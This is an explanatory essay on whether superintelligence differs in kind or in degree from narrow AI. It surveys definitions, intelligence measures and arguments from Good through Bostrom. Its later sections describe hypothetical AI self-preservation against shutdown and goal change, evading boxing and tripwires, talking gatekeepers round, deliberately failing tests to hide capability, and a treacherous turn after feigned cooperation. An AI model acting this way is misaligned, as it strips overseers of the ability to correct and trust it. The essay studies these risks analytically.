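# Does superintelligence differ in kind from narrow AI?

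## What narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence are

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers both to systems built to do what takes intelligence in people and to the branch of computing that builds them. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, counts as AI any artificial computational system whose complex behaviour helps it reach goals. This definition covers a chess program and would also cover a machine that could do everything a person can. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans, or large groups of them, across nearly all cognitive tasks.

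People who study AI disagree about whether superintelligence would differ from today's AI in kind or only in degree. The answer matters because engineers learn to control machines by building them, watching them fail and fixing what went wrong. If the difference is only in degree, that experience carries over to superintelligence. If it is in kind, success in controlling today's systems is weak evidence about later ones, and the first real test of a control method might come on a system that its makers could not stop.

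The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued early on, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that superintelligence "would not be just another technological development" and that it raises ethical issues "quite distinct" from those of existing automation. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports a similar recent worry from Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer at Meta, who finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of a system a thousand times smarter than they are in every field. But Wang is describing a difference in degree, while Bostrom is claiming a difference in kind, and arguments about superintelligence often slide from one to the other.

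### The basic terms

*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, collected 101 definitions across 69 terms for advanced AI. Most of the dispute involves only a few of these terms. An AI that performs well in one domain, such as chess or the structure of proteins, is narrow no matter how well it performs there. General AI, or AGI, is about as able as a typical person across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence, often shortened to ASI for artificial superintelligence, is the far stronger system described above.

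Since September 2026, the US government has called all AI "Super Intelligence", because the White House's executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) attaches the phrase to the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, which covers even an ordinary spam filter. The debate about control concerns the older, unrelated sense of the term.

The older sense goes back at least to 1997, when Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". His definition, preserved in the wiki entry by TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala, includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among those fields. A machine that outdid every mathematician but could not negotiate would not meet this definition.

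In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three forms. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter, sets them out:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it improves when someone adds more of them or organises them better.
- A quality superintelligence carries out intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot do at all, in roughly the way that people do things other animals cannot.

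Speed and numbers are matters of degree, though they help with different work. In the guide's example, a person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would be only a little quicker than one. Quality sounds more like a difference in kind. But Bostrom also held that each form could eventually produce the others, so all three have the same "indirect reach" even if they start out good at different things. If he is right, a system that was only very fast could eventually design one of better quality, and the distinction between degree and kind would not last long.

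### Performance, generality and autonomy

Definitions like Bostrom's leave a good deal open, including how much smarter "much" means and how many fields count as "practically every". Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) tried to be more specific by proposing a grid in *Position*, usually cited as "Levels of AGI". One axis is performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill. The other is generality, meaning the range of tasks it does that well. The performance levels rise through the human range, from an ordinary person to the best human or human team, and the top level begins where that range ends.

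| Performance level | Threshold | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a simple rule-based program | ChatGPT, as of September 2023 |
| Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly, a grammar checker | None |
| Exceptional | 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (the board game Go) | None |
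| Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish (chess) | None; such a system would be an ASI |

AlphaFold is in the highest row of the narrow column. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks better than the world's top scientists can, but it does nothing else. Superhuman performance is therefore not enough to make a system a superintelligence. People have used superhuman narrow systems for years without losing control of them.

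A general system's level is the minimum performance it reaches on most tasks, so it can perform well above that level on some of them. In 2023 Morris and colleagues judged the best language models competent at short essays and simple coding but only "emerging" at most tasks, including mathematics. In 2026 Google DeepMind researchers wrote that current models were already superhuman in many respects, though not yet general enough to count as AGI.

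The grid's creators provide no tests for it and decline to say what share of tasks a system must pass. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, adds that there is no agreed procedure for changing the levels over time, so the laboratory that wrote them also controls them. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) finds that existing tests don't cover the breadth of human cognition or allow robust comparisons between machines and people.

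The table's two columns are the bigger problem when asking whether the difference is one of kind or degree. With only "narrow" and "general" to choose from, any system that moves between them appears to jump. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat generality as graded. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes their scale as having five levels, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied those tasks are. On this scale the jump becomes a series of steps, so part of the apparent gulf between narrow AI and AGI comes from the table having only two columns.

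Autonomy, the degree to which a system chooses and carries out steps without a person directing it, is separate from both axes. Morris and colleagues give it its own scale, which runs from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully autonomous agent. A system can rank high on one of the three scales and low on another. A grammar checker performs at expert level but remains a tool. A car that drove itself everywhere would be highly autonomous but still narrow. A language model that summarises documents on request has breadth but little autonomy. On their account, greater capability, meaning what a system can do when given a task, "unlocks" higher autonomy but does not determine it, so people may build an AGI and decide not to let it act alone.

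If people choose how much autonomy an AI system has, they also choose some of the danger. But in defining their highest level of autonomy, Morris and colleagues assume that the system acts as people want without continuous oversight and consults them when it should. The two sides dispute whether anyone can build a very capable system like that.

The last term, power, means the ability to change the world. It depends on access and resources as well as capability, so a mediocre system that runs a bank's payments has more power than a brilliant one on a computer with no network connection.

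### One number for intelligence

Whether intelligence comes in degrees at all is easier to discuss with a measure in hand. The best-known candidate comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They surveyed definitions by psychologists and boiled them down to one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Then they turned the phrase into a formula:

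$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

The symbols have the following meanings.

- $\pi$ is the agent, the thing whose intelligence is in question. Formally it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or the odds of each possible action.
- $\mu$ is an environment, which amounts to a task: it fixes what the agent observes and what reward it receives after each action.
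- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate, provided that the total reward on offer never exceeds 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's score on the task, the total reward it can expect to collect there, between 0 and 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the task: the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight the task carries. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so a task with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one about a millionth.
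- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the sum of all the weighted scores, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Legg and Hutter justify giving simpler environments more weight by appealing to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. An intelligent person would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next. People regard 10 as the clever answer because its rule is simpler, and an agent that reasons this way will do well on a measure that favours simple environments.

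Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, scores low on this measure. It scores very high at chess, but chess is one fairly complex task with a small weight, and Deep Blue scores almost nothing on everything else. Legg and Hutter show that a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would rank above it. They also point out that if the rules of chess changed slightly, Kasparov would still be formidable, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. AIXI, a theoretical agent that always picks the action with the highest expected future reward, gets the maximum possible score.

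Nobody can compute $\Upsilon$ for a real system, since no program can work out $K$ in general. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls this the measure's major downside. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) objects that the formula puts very high weight on the simplest problems, where a highly intelligent agent may have no advantage. Legg and Hutter themselves allowed that a person's universal intelligence might not be high compared with that of some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain specialises in handling signals from the senses. The formula puts every agent on a single scale, but nobody knows where "human level" falls on it.

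### Where superintelligence begins

Google DeepMind's account of superintelligence relies on this distinction. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses AGI for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. An ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, which is the effort of an entire research field or a very large company. It must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less, and on virtually every kind of task that people care about. AlphaFold and AlphaGo don't qualify because each is superhuman in only one domain.

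Technology is fixed at 2010 because better tools make people more capable, so a standard based on human performance would otherwise keep moving. In the extreme case, a human team could meet any challenge by building an ASI and giving it the problem. Static thresholds have caused trouble before. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* reports that US export rules of the 1990s defined a "high-performance computer" by a fixed speed, and that regulators had to raise the figure six times within a decade.

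Even with such a demanding bar, Genewein and colleagues see a continuum from AGI to ASI and beyond. They start from the Legg–Hutter score. If every agent has a score, then AGI and ASI are regions on one scale and need no exact border between them. Human level is not a special point on that scale, and they think AI is unlikely to stall there. Engineers can copy a program with everything it has learned, run it faster on better chips, enlarge its working memory and pool the experience of many copies. Brains have none of these advantages, which all grow with computing power. AIXI is at the top of the scale, which real systems can approach but never reach. They also stress that an ASI would still face physical and mathematical limits and would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful.

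This is a reasonable way to think about progress, but an average over infinitely many tasks can rise smoothly while performance on one important task jumps. Genewein and colleagues accept that the abilities of real systems may be jagged. Although their measure is continuous, they describe the ASI they are worried about as "a clear step change" above AGI. Their paper also isn't independent support for the idea of a single scale, because Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who devised the score, are among its fourteen authors, and Legg also co-wrote "Levels of AGI".

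The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that any AGI would already be superintelligent. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, calls an agent general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. He argues that people don't meet this definition, because narrow programs already do things he doubts an unaided human could learn, such as estimating a face from a voice, recovering passwords from the sound of typing and telling a person's age and smoking habits from a picture of the retina. He also uses an example from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in which a surgeon randomly rewires the million or so fibres of an infant's optic nerve. The child would never learn to see as well as other people, although the scrambled signal would contain the same information. A truly general agent would have the abilities of every possible narrow AI, so it would be superintelligent from the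 start. Yampolskiy concludes that the debate over how fast AI would pass from human level to superintelligence is settled "from definitions" in favour of a sudden leap, and that the prospects for control are worse than people suppose.

A definition cannot establish all of that. Yampolskiy has shown that humans are not general in his sense, but not that the systems companies build will be. An AI as able as a typical person, which is what most people mean by AGI, might come first, and that stage could last for years. His examples also weaken his conclusion about control, since the programs that do these humanly impossible things are narrow and run in laboratories without causing trouble. His more modest claim that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many tasks, which Genewein and colleagues share, is better supported. A machine that exactly matches people at every task will probably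 never exist.

### Three senses of "different in kind"

Yampolskiy, like Bostrom before him, worries about the control problem, which is how to ensure that an AI more capable than its makers acts as they intend, or that they can stop it. One approach is alignment, which means making the system's aims match what its makers or users want. Another is supervision, where people or other machines check what the system does and step in. Supervision gets harder as the capability gap between a system and its supervisors grows. Bostrom argues that both approaches would fail for superintelligence. His argument relies on more than one idea of what makes superintelligence different, as do the replies to it, and there are at least three such ideas in the debate.

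The claim that superintelligence differs in kind may mean that it would have a *new property*, one that narrow AI lacks altogether. A motorbike differs from a bicycle in this way because it has an engine, which no improvement to the pedals or tyres would produce. Anyone making this claim has to name the property and show that narrow systems lack it, which is difficult. Learning without human teachers is a popular candidate, but narrow game-playing programs have done that for years. Morris and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence might have skills no human has, such as reading thoughts from brain signals or talking with animals, but they cite early research on both that uses existing AI.

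A second possibility is a *threshold*, a level past which a method of control stops working even though capability rises smoothly. A growing puppy gains a little weight each week and acquires no new property, but one day it pulls over the small child walking it on a lead. With AI, the method might be a person reading through a system's answers, which works for as long as that person can recognise a wrong one. The continuum that Genewein and colleagues describe is evidence against a new property but not against a threshold, since the dog's weight also rose continuously. Researchers can look for a threshold experimentally by gradually widening the capability gap between supervisor and system and recording where supervision fails.

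The remaining sense is a *loss of evidence*, where people can no longer use their experience with earlier systems to predict how the new one will behave. A learner may drive faultlessly for fifty lessons beside an instructor who has a second brake pedal, but an insurer would still know little about how that person drives alone, at night, with friends in the back. The driver has gained no new property and need not be more skilful, but the conditions that produced the good record are gone. For AI, the worry is that every reassuring test so far took place while people could still correct or switch off the system. Emergent abilities, which appear in larger models without any sign of them in the results of smaller ones, would also make the record misleading. This sense is the hardest to investigate, because any test that researchers can run before superintelligence exists is a test of an earlier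 system.

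## 1965–2010: the first arguments that smarter-than-human machines would be unpredictable

In the 1960s, the British statistician I. J. Good raised, almost in passing, the idea that experience with early machines might not carry over to later ones. Other writers later developed it into an argument that nobody can predict a mind smarter than their own. Some of them then found that such a mind would be quite predictable in certain respects.

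### Good's ultraintelligent machine

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion".

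Good concluded that people would never have to invent anything again after the first such machine, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers sometimes omit this condition. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, for example, quotes the passage but stops just before it. Yet most of the risk lies in whether the condition holds. Good expected the machine itself to supply the method of control, and people could rely on its instructions only if they already had grounds to trust it. He had been blunter in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), where he wrote that the explosion might lead to utopia or to human extermination, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings", which people would now call alignment.

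Good also answered two objections. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a poor investment, but guessed it was "fairly probable" that twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent one. The other objection came from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because the first machine would lose its job. Good replied that the machine could instead improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

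I. J. Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain a vast artificial neural network and learn from reward and punishment, somewhat as a child does. He expected his own theory of the brain to explain part of its behaviour. He did not claim to know how its successors would work, because other machines would design them, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" What engineers had learned from their own designs might not apply to designs by machines, which is a loss of evidence in the sense set out above. The loss would matter less if progress were slow. If each generation lasted twenty years, people would have time to study it before the next one arrived.

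### Vinge's wall across the future

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, came to the idea through his fiction and made unpredictability his main point. *Vingean uncertainty*, a wiki article on the idea, quotes his recollection of trying to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected the story, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

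In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) extended this from fiction to history. He argued that the creation of greater-than-human intelligence would be a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He called this point the Singularity and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge argued by analogy that a machine able to simulate possibilities much faster than people do would be as far from the human past as people are from other animals. In his account, animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection works, while people run through possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought Good had missed the most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would not be humanity's tool any more than people are the tools of rabbits.

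The analogy does not support as strong a conclusion as Vinge drew from it. Rabbits have no theories, so their failure to understand people is weak evidence that people, who do have theories of minds, would understand nothing about a smarter one. Vinge himself speculates in the same essay about what work would remain for human-level machines after the Singularity and how superhuman minds might treat people. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, questioned him in an email discussion and reported that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable" and would accept "qualitatively less understandable". In another message, Hanson described "a vast region of predictability" between a wind-up toy and something incomprehensible. The useful question is therefore which facts about a smarter mind are predictable.

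### Unpredictable moves, predictable wins

In *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, imagined playing chess against Garry Kasparov, the former world champion. A weak player who could predict exactly where Kasparov would move in every position could make those moves and play just as well. A weak player therefore cannot predict Kasparov's moves, but can predict with great confidence that Kasparov will win.

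The Elo system, which chess players use to rate one another, puts numbers on that confidence:

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

Here $d$ is the stronger player's rating minus the weaker player's, and $E$ is the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. Equal players have $d = 0$ and an expected score of 0.5. With a lead of 400 points, $10^{-d/400}$ is 0.1, so $E$ is 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and the weaker player can expect about nine points in a hundred games. With a lead of 800 points, $E$ is 1/1.01, or about 0.99, and the weaker player can expect about one point in a hundred games.

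The formula does not include individual moves. As the skill gap widens, the weaker player gradually gets worse at predicting the moves and better at predicting the result.

Yudkowsky used a thought experiment to argue that a stronger player's unpredictability is more than the weaker player's ignorance. He imagined playing chess against a computer that chose its moves at random, using the probabilities he would assign to Kasparov's possible moves in each position. His expectations about the next move would be the same for both opponents, but he would easily beat the computer and lose badly to Kasparov. A surprising move from the computer would probably be a blunder, while one from Kasparov would probably mean that he had seen something Yudkowsky had missed.

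The prediction works because everyone knows what Kasparov is trying to do. In *Belief in Intelligence*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky cannot predict each turn, but he knows where the car will end up because the friend knows the roads and wants him to catch his flight. A reader objected that the same is true of a thermostat, which keeps a room at 20°C although nobody can say when it will switch on the heating. The objection is correct and limits the argument, because anything that adjusts its actions to reach a target has predictable results and unpredictable steps, whether or not it is intelligent.

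It also means that the prediction is only as good as our knowledge of the target. The target is obvious in the chess and airport examples, but people worry about getting a superintelligence's target wrong. Someone who knew only that the system was extremely capable could be confident that it would achieve its target, but wouldn't know whether the result would be good.

### From the chessboard to the open world

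If nobody can predict a better player's moves, narrow AI became unpredictable long ago. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014) note in *The ethics of artificial intelligence* that the programmers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, "necessarily sacrificed" their ability to predict its specific play. Yampolskiy (2019) offers a proof that no one can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system. Even if the proof is sound, it does not identify a new property of superintelligence, since the same reasoning applies to chess programs, which people have used for decades.

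Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that even a program less competent than a person may do unexpected things, because it searches among options that people find hard to handle. Superior intelligence also isn't always enough to cause this kind of surprise. In noughts and crosses, anyone who knows the basic strategies can hold a perfect player to a draw.

Arbital's wiki article *Vinge's Principle* says only that the maker of a superhuman chess program gives up predicting its moves "without machine aid". If the program involves no randomness, someone with a second copy can still find out its next move by giving the copy the same position. This method is less useful outside chess, because a tester cannot exactly reproduce the world in which a general system will act, including the people who will respond to it.

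A chess program is harmless because the rules list every action available to it, and the worst that can happen is a lost game. A novice cannot imagine every move it might make, but knows that it won't knock the board over. In the open world, there is no complete list of possible actions. Yudkowsky asks what people in the eleventh century would have thought of two ways to cool a house. They could have understood a scheme to run river water over nearby surfaces, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because they did not know the facts that make it work. Similarly, a system with knowledge that people lack might succeed by a plan they could read in full without seeing what it would do.

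On this account, two things change between narrow AI and superintelligence. First, people can no longer check a system's plans just by reading them once the plans depend on facts they don't know. Second, a long safe record in closed games is little evidence of how a system will behave when it has no fixed list of possible actions. But neither change depends on intelligence alone. A superintelligence that could only make chess moves would be as confined as Deep Blue, and the mediocre program that runs a bank's payments already acts in the open world.

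Vinge thought that people would fail to build the equivalent of a chessboard around a superintelligence. He was responding to a proposal he attributed to the engineer Eric Drexler, who suggested using rules or physical confinement so that people could examine a superhuman machine's results and use them safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. One day for the captors would be about 2,700 years for the prisoner, who would surely find some "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. Vinge also expected that any rules built into the machine's mind that were strict enough to be safe would make it clearly less able than unrestricted machines, and that competition would favour the dangerous kind.

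The prisoner story is persuasive mostly because it assumes that the captors act on the prisoner's advice. If they never used it, they would have little reason to keep such a prisoner. The argument about competition applies wherever a safety measure makes a product worse, even if no superintelligence is involved.

### Aims that almost any goal requires

The chess argument lets us predict results only when we know the goal. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that some of a capable system's aims are predictable even when its final goal is not. He used "drives" for tendencies that will be present in sufficiently advanced AI systems "unless explicitly counteracted". MIRI lists five: to improve itself, to be rational, to keep its original goals, to acquire resources and to protect itself.

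A system whose only goal was to win as many chess tournaments as possible, and which, unlike Deep Blue, could act away from the board, would have a reason to get more computing power, because it could then search more positions. It would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't win while it is off. It would also have a reason to resist having its goal changed to winning at draughts, because it would then win fewer chess tournaments. It would have these reasons even if it felt no fear, greed or dislike of people, and they would also apply if its goal were to translate novels or cure malaria. This pattern, in which very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, is called instrumental convergence.

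*Vingean uncertainty* gives an example of how Omohundro's argument helps with prediction. If explorers found a huge alien machine containing superconducting cables, they could infer that the cables carried electricity efficiently without knowing what the aliens wanted the electricity for. Vinge's wall is therefore not completely opaque. Unfortunately, the predictions are mostly bad news, because the predictable aims are the ones that would set a system against people who wanted to correct it or use the same resources.

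The argument has exceptions. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, or to be as unintelligent as possible. Omohundro discusses unusual systems that would want to change their own utility functions, the numerical scores they use to rank outcomes. More importantly, "unless explicitly counteracted" means that the drives are defaults. Engineers can try to design against them, but the argument doesn't establish how hard that will be.

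A further assumption is that the system has a fairly stable goal, plans towards it, and represents itself as something in the world that people can switch off or alter. It could not act on these reasons otherwise. Deep Blue had a goal and planned, but its plans contained only chess moves. The capacity to include oneself in a plan is the best candidate for a new property in these early arguments. It would distinguish a superintelligence from Deep Blue, but not from a much less capable general system, which might also have it.

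### Chalmers's version of the explosion

Good had packed the explosion into two sentences. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers took them apart in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*. He used "AI" for a machine of at least human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

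1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.
4. Therefore there will be AI++.

Chalmers argued that each step would follow unless something prevented it, such as a disaster or a decision not to build the next machine. His time scale was also slower than Vinge's. He allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the next two.

Chalmers based the second premise on extendible methods, which people can improve to get more intelligent results. Engineering is usually extendible, but ordinary human reproduction isn't, even though it creates human-level intelligence. The third premise, which goes from slightly superhuman to vastly superhuman intelligence, rests on what he called a proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

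Good's argument establishes that improvement could continue, but not that the improvements would add up to much. If each generation of machines is 10 per cent more capable than the one before, then after fifty generations the machines are more than a hundred times as capable as the first. If the gains instead shrink by half each time, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, every machine still designs a better one, as Good said, but capability levels off about 21 per cent above its starting point.

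These percentages presuppose a scale of intelligence, which nobody has. Chalmers tried to do without one. His argument requires only some capacity that increases the ability to create systems with more of that capacity, and that rises along with the other abilities people care about. Whether such a capacity exists is an empirical question that no definition of intelligence can settle. Inventors often find the easy improvements first, which is a reason to doubt that it exists, but better designers also find improvements that worse ones overlooked. MIRI reports that Chalmers thought an intelligence explosion was more likely than not by 2100.

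Vinge's Principle complicates the chain, because each machine would be unable to predict exactly what a smarter successor would do, just as people could not predict exactly what the first machine would do. If Omohundro is right that capable systems tend to protect their goals, a machine might have good reason to delay building a successor until it could be sure that the successor shared its goals. This may also have been a good reason for the machine in Good's science fiction story to hesitate, although that machine was worried about its job.

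### What no intellect could foresee

Returns to intelligence might also diminish because parts of the world are hard to predict. Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson argue this in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, using chaos theory, the study of systems in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather is the standard example. Simulations predict it fairly well for a few days, but after about ten days they are less accurate than historical averages for the same place.

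More intelligence adds little foresight in a chaotic system. If errors double every day, a forecaster who measures the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely gains only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Quantum mechanics also rules out perfectly precise measurement. Heninger and Johnson suggest that parts of human behaviour may be chaotic too, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to manipulate a person precisely over a long period. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* discusses a broader argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that the unpredictability of the environment makes intelligence beyond a certain point "only of limited benefit".

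A limit on all intellects does not show that people are close to it. How far the best human forecasters are from that limit has to be measured, and serious measurement began only in the 2020s. A good deal also remains predictable in chaotic systems. AI Impacts, a research group, notes that people can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system even when they cannot predict exactly what it will do.

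Readers of Heninger and Johnson's essay raised a stronger objection: good plans can avoid depending on unpredictable things. People cannot forecast next month's weather, so they build houses that withstand whatever comes. An expert pinball player cannot calculate where the ball will go after a dozen bounces, so they keep it where the flippers can control it. Likewise, a superintelligence that wanted to influence someone could watch how the person reacted and adjust, without needing to foresee a year of their thoughts. This requires continued contact, so one reader concluded that a person could shake off a weakly superintelligent manipulator by going on a nature retreat.

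## 2014–2022: Bostrom's control problem and its critics

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) combined three ideas that existed by 2010 into an argument that superintelligence would be dangerous: Good's intelligence explosion, Vinge's unpredictable minds and Omohundro's drives. He concluded that the control problem "looks quite difficult" and that people would probably get only one attempt at it, though he also warned that many of the book's points were "probably wrong".

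### The argument step by step

Bostrom develops his case over several chapters. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People may build a machine about as intelligent as themselves, and it could then improve itself into a superintelligence, perhaps quickly.
2. The first superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody could stop it from taking control of the world.
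3. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.
4. Most final goals give a system reasons to acquire resources and to stop people from switching it off.
5. People need those resources to live, and they might get in the way.
6. So unless its makers have limited what it can do or shaped what it wants, the first superintelligence could plausibly wipe out humanity.
7. Its makers cannot find out whether they have succeeded by watching how it behaves beforehand.
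8. So they need a control method that works on the first superintelligence, and they need it before that system exists.

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that intelligence and goals can vary independently. It implies that a sufficiently intelligent machine would not necessarily work out what is right and then do it. But the thesis is about what is possible, and it does not establish how likely a real system is to have bad goals.

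Nothing in the list requires superintelligence to have a property that every lesser system lacks. The decisive strategic advantage is a threshold of power, so it also depends on how capable everyone else is. The claim about watching behaviour describes a loss of evidence. Bostrom calls a failure "malignant" if it ruins humanity's future, and he points out that there can be at most one, so engineers could not learn from it as they learn from other failures.

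### Limiting what it can do, shaping what it wants

Bostrom sorts the remedies into two families. Capability control limits what a system can do, and motivation selection shapes what it wants.

| Family | Method | What the makers do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability control | Boxing | Cut the system off from networks and machinery | Someone has to read its answers, and it may talk that person round |
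| Capability control | Incentives | Reward good conduct and penalise bad | Penalties do not restrain a system that nobody can overpower |
| Capability control | Stunting | Give it slow hardware or little information | Too little stunting is unsafe, and too much leaves ordinary software |
| Capability control | Tripwires | Shut it down at the first sign of danger | It may find a way round them, or impatient managers may restart it |
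| Motivation selection | Direct specification | Write down its rules or goals | Words such as "harm" are hard to make precise |
| Motivation selection | Domesticity | Give it only modest aims | Even a modest aim can justify drastic precautions |
| Motivation selection | Indirect normativity | Give it a way to work out good values for itself | A mistake in the method affects every value it arrives at |
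| Motivation selection | Augmentation | Start with a well-motivated mind and make it smarter | Its motives may change on the way |

One of Bostrom's incentive schemes shows how a control can wear out. He imagines an AI that values only certain secret strings of numbers. Its operators hand the strings over one at a time while it cooperates, and destroy them if it tries to seize them. The first string provides 99 per cent of all the value the AI can get, the second provides 99 per cent of what is left, and so on. The next string is therefore always worth 99 times as much as all the later ones together. The AI will cooperate if it believes that rebelling carries at least a 2 per cent risk of losing the next string and that cooperating carries a risk of less than 1 per cent.

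Those two percentages depend on the capability gap. A more capable AI might calculate that it could seize the strings with only a 0.5 per cent risk of failure, while its operators would be as likely as ever to fall ill, change their minds or misjudge its work. It would then have crossed a threshold of capability beyond which it would do better by rebelling, even though its goal had not changed.

Bostrom recommends some of these limits as extra precautions during development, but none as the main defence. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading guide to the chapter, suggests that boxing, stunting and tripwires mostly gain time, because a less careful developer can still build an unrestrained system. Rudnick (2019) holds in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem* that only something at least as intelligent as a superintelligence could limit it. Rudnick admits that a fungus can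 control an ant, but applies the rule only to superintelligences, and so assumes that they differ in kind.

### Perverse instantiation

Motivation selection should last better, since a system that really wanted to avoid harm would get better at avoiding it as it became more capable. But it is difficult to say what people want. Bostrom calls it perverse instantiation when a system satisfies its stated goal in a way that violates its makers' intentions.

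Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. If its makers forbade it to touch the facial muscles, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. A superintelligence told to make people happy could implant electrodes in their pleasure centres. Bostrom also considers giving the machine a conscience, with the goal of avoiding feelings of guilt, which it could achieve by removing whatever part of itself produces guilt.

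Bostrom accepts that a superintelligence might know what its programmers had in mind when they wrote "happy". But its goal would be to make people happy, which is different from doing what the programmers meant. Knowing what they meant would mainly help it appear to follow their intentions until they could no longer interfere.

Modest goals can go wrong too. A system that has to make a million paperclips can never be certain that it has counted correctly, so it always has some reason to build more equipment and check again. In another of Bostrom's examples, an AI turns the Solar System into computing hardware to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The damage would come from the hardware rather than the answer, and only if nobody could stop the system from building it.

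A perverse way to achieve a goal may exist from the start, but an AI may not yet be able to carry it out. Suppose an AI's goal is to please its project's sponsor. While it is weak, it can do so only by giving useful answers, being good company and making money. The sponsor grows more satisfied as the AI improves, until the AI becomes able to produce pleasure directly by implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain.

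### The treacherous turn

Bostrom calls this kind of reversal the treacherous turn, in which a system cooperates while it is weak, then acts on its real goal once it is strong enough that opposition no longer matters. The sponsor's AI need not have been hiding anything, since it may only just have thought of the electrodes. In the more famous version, the AI behaves well as a strategy. If it expects its makers to release it if it behaves well and rewrite it if it doesn't, it has a reason to behave well whatever it wants. It might also fail difficult tests on purpose to hide how capable it has become.

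Bostrom imagines decades in which self-driving cars and military robots have fewer accidents as they become more intelligent. People conclude that smarter AI is safer AI, which is true of every system they have tried. But past a threshold he calls a "pivot point", more intelligence makes a system more dangerous, and the earlier safety record is no longer evidence that smarter systems will be safer.

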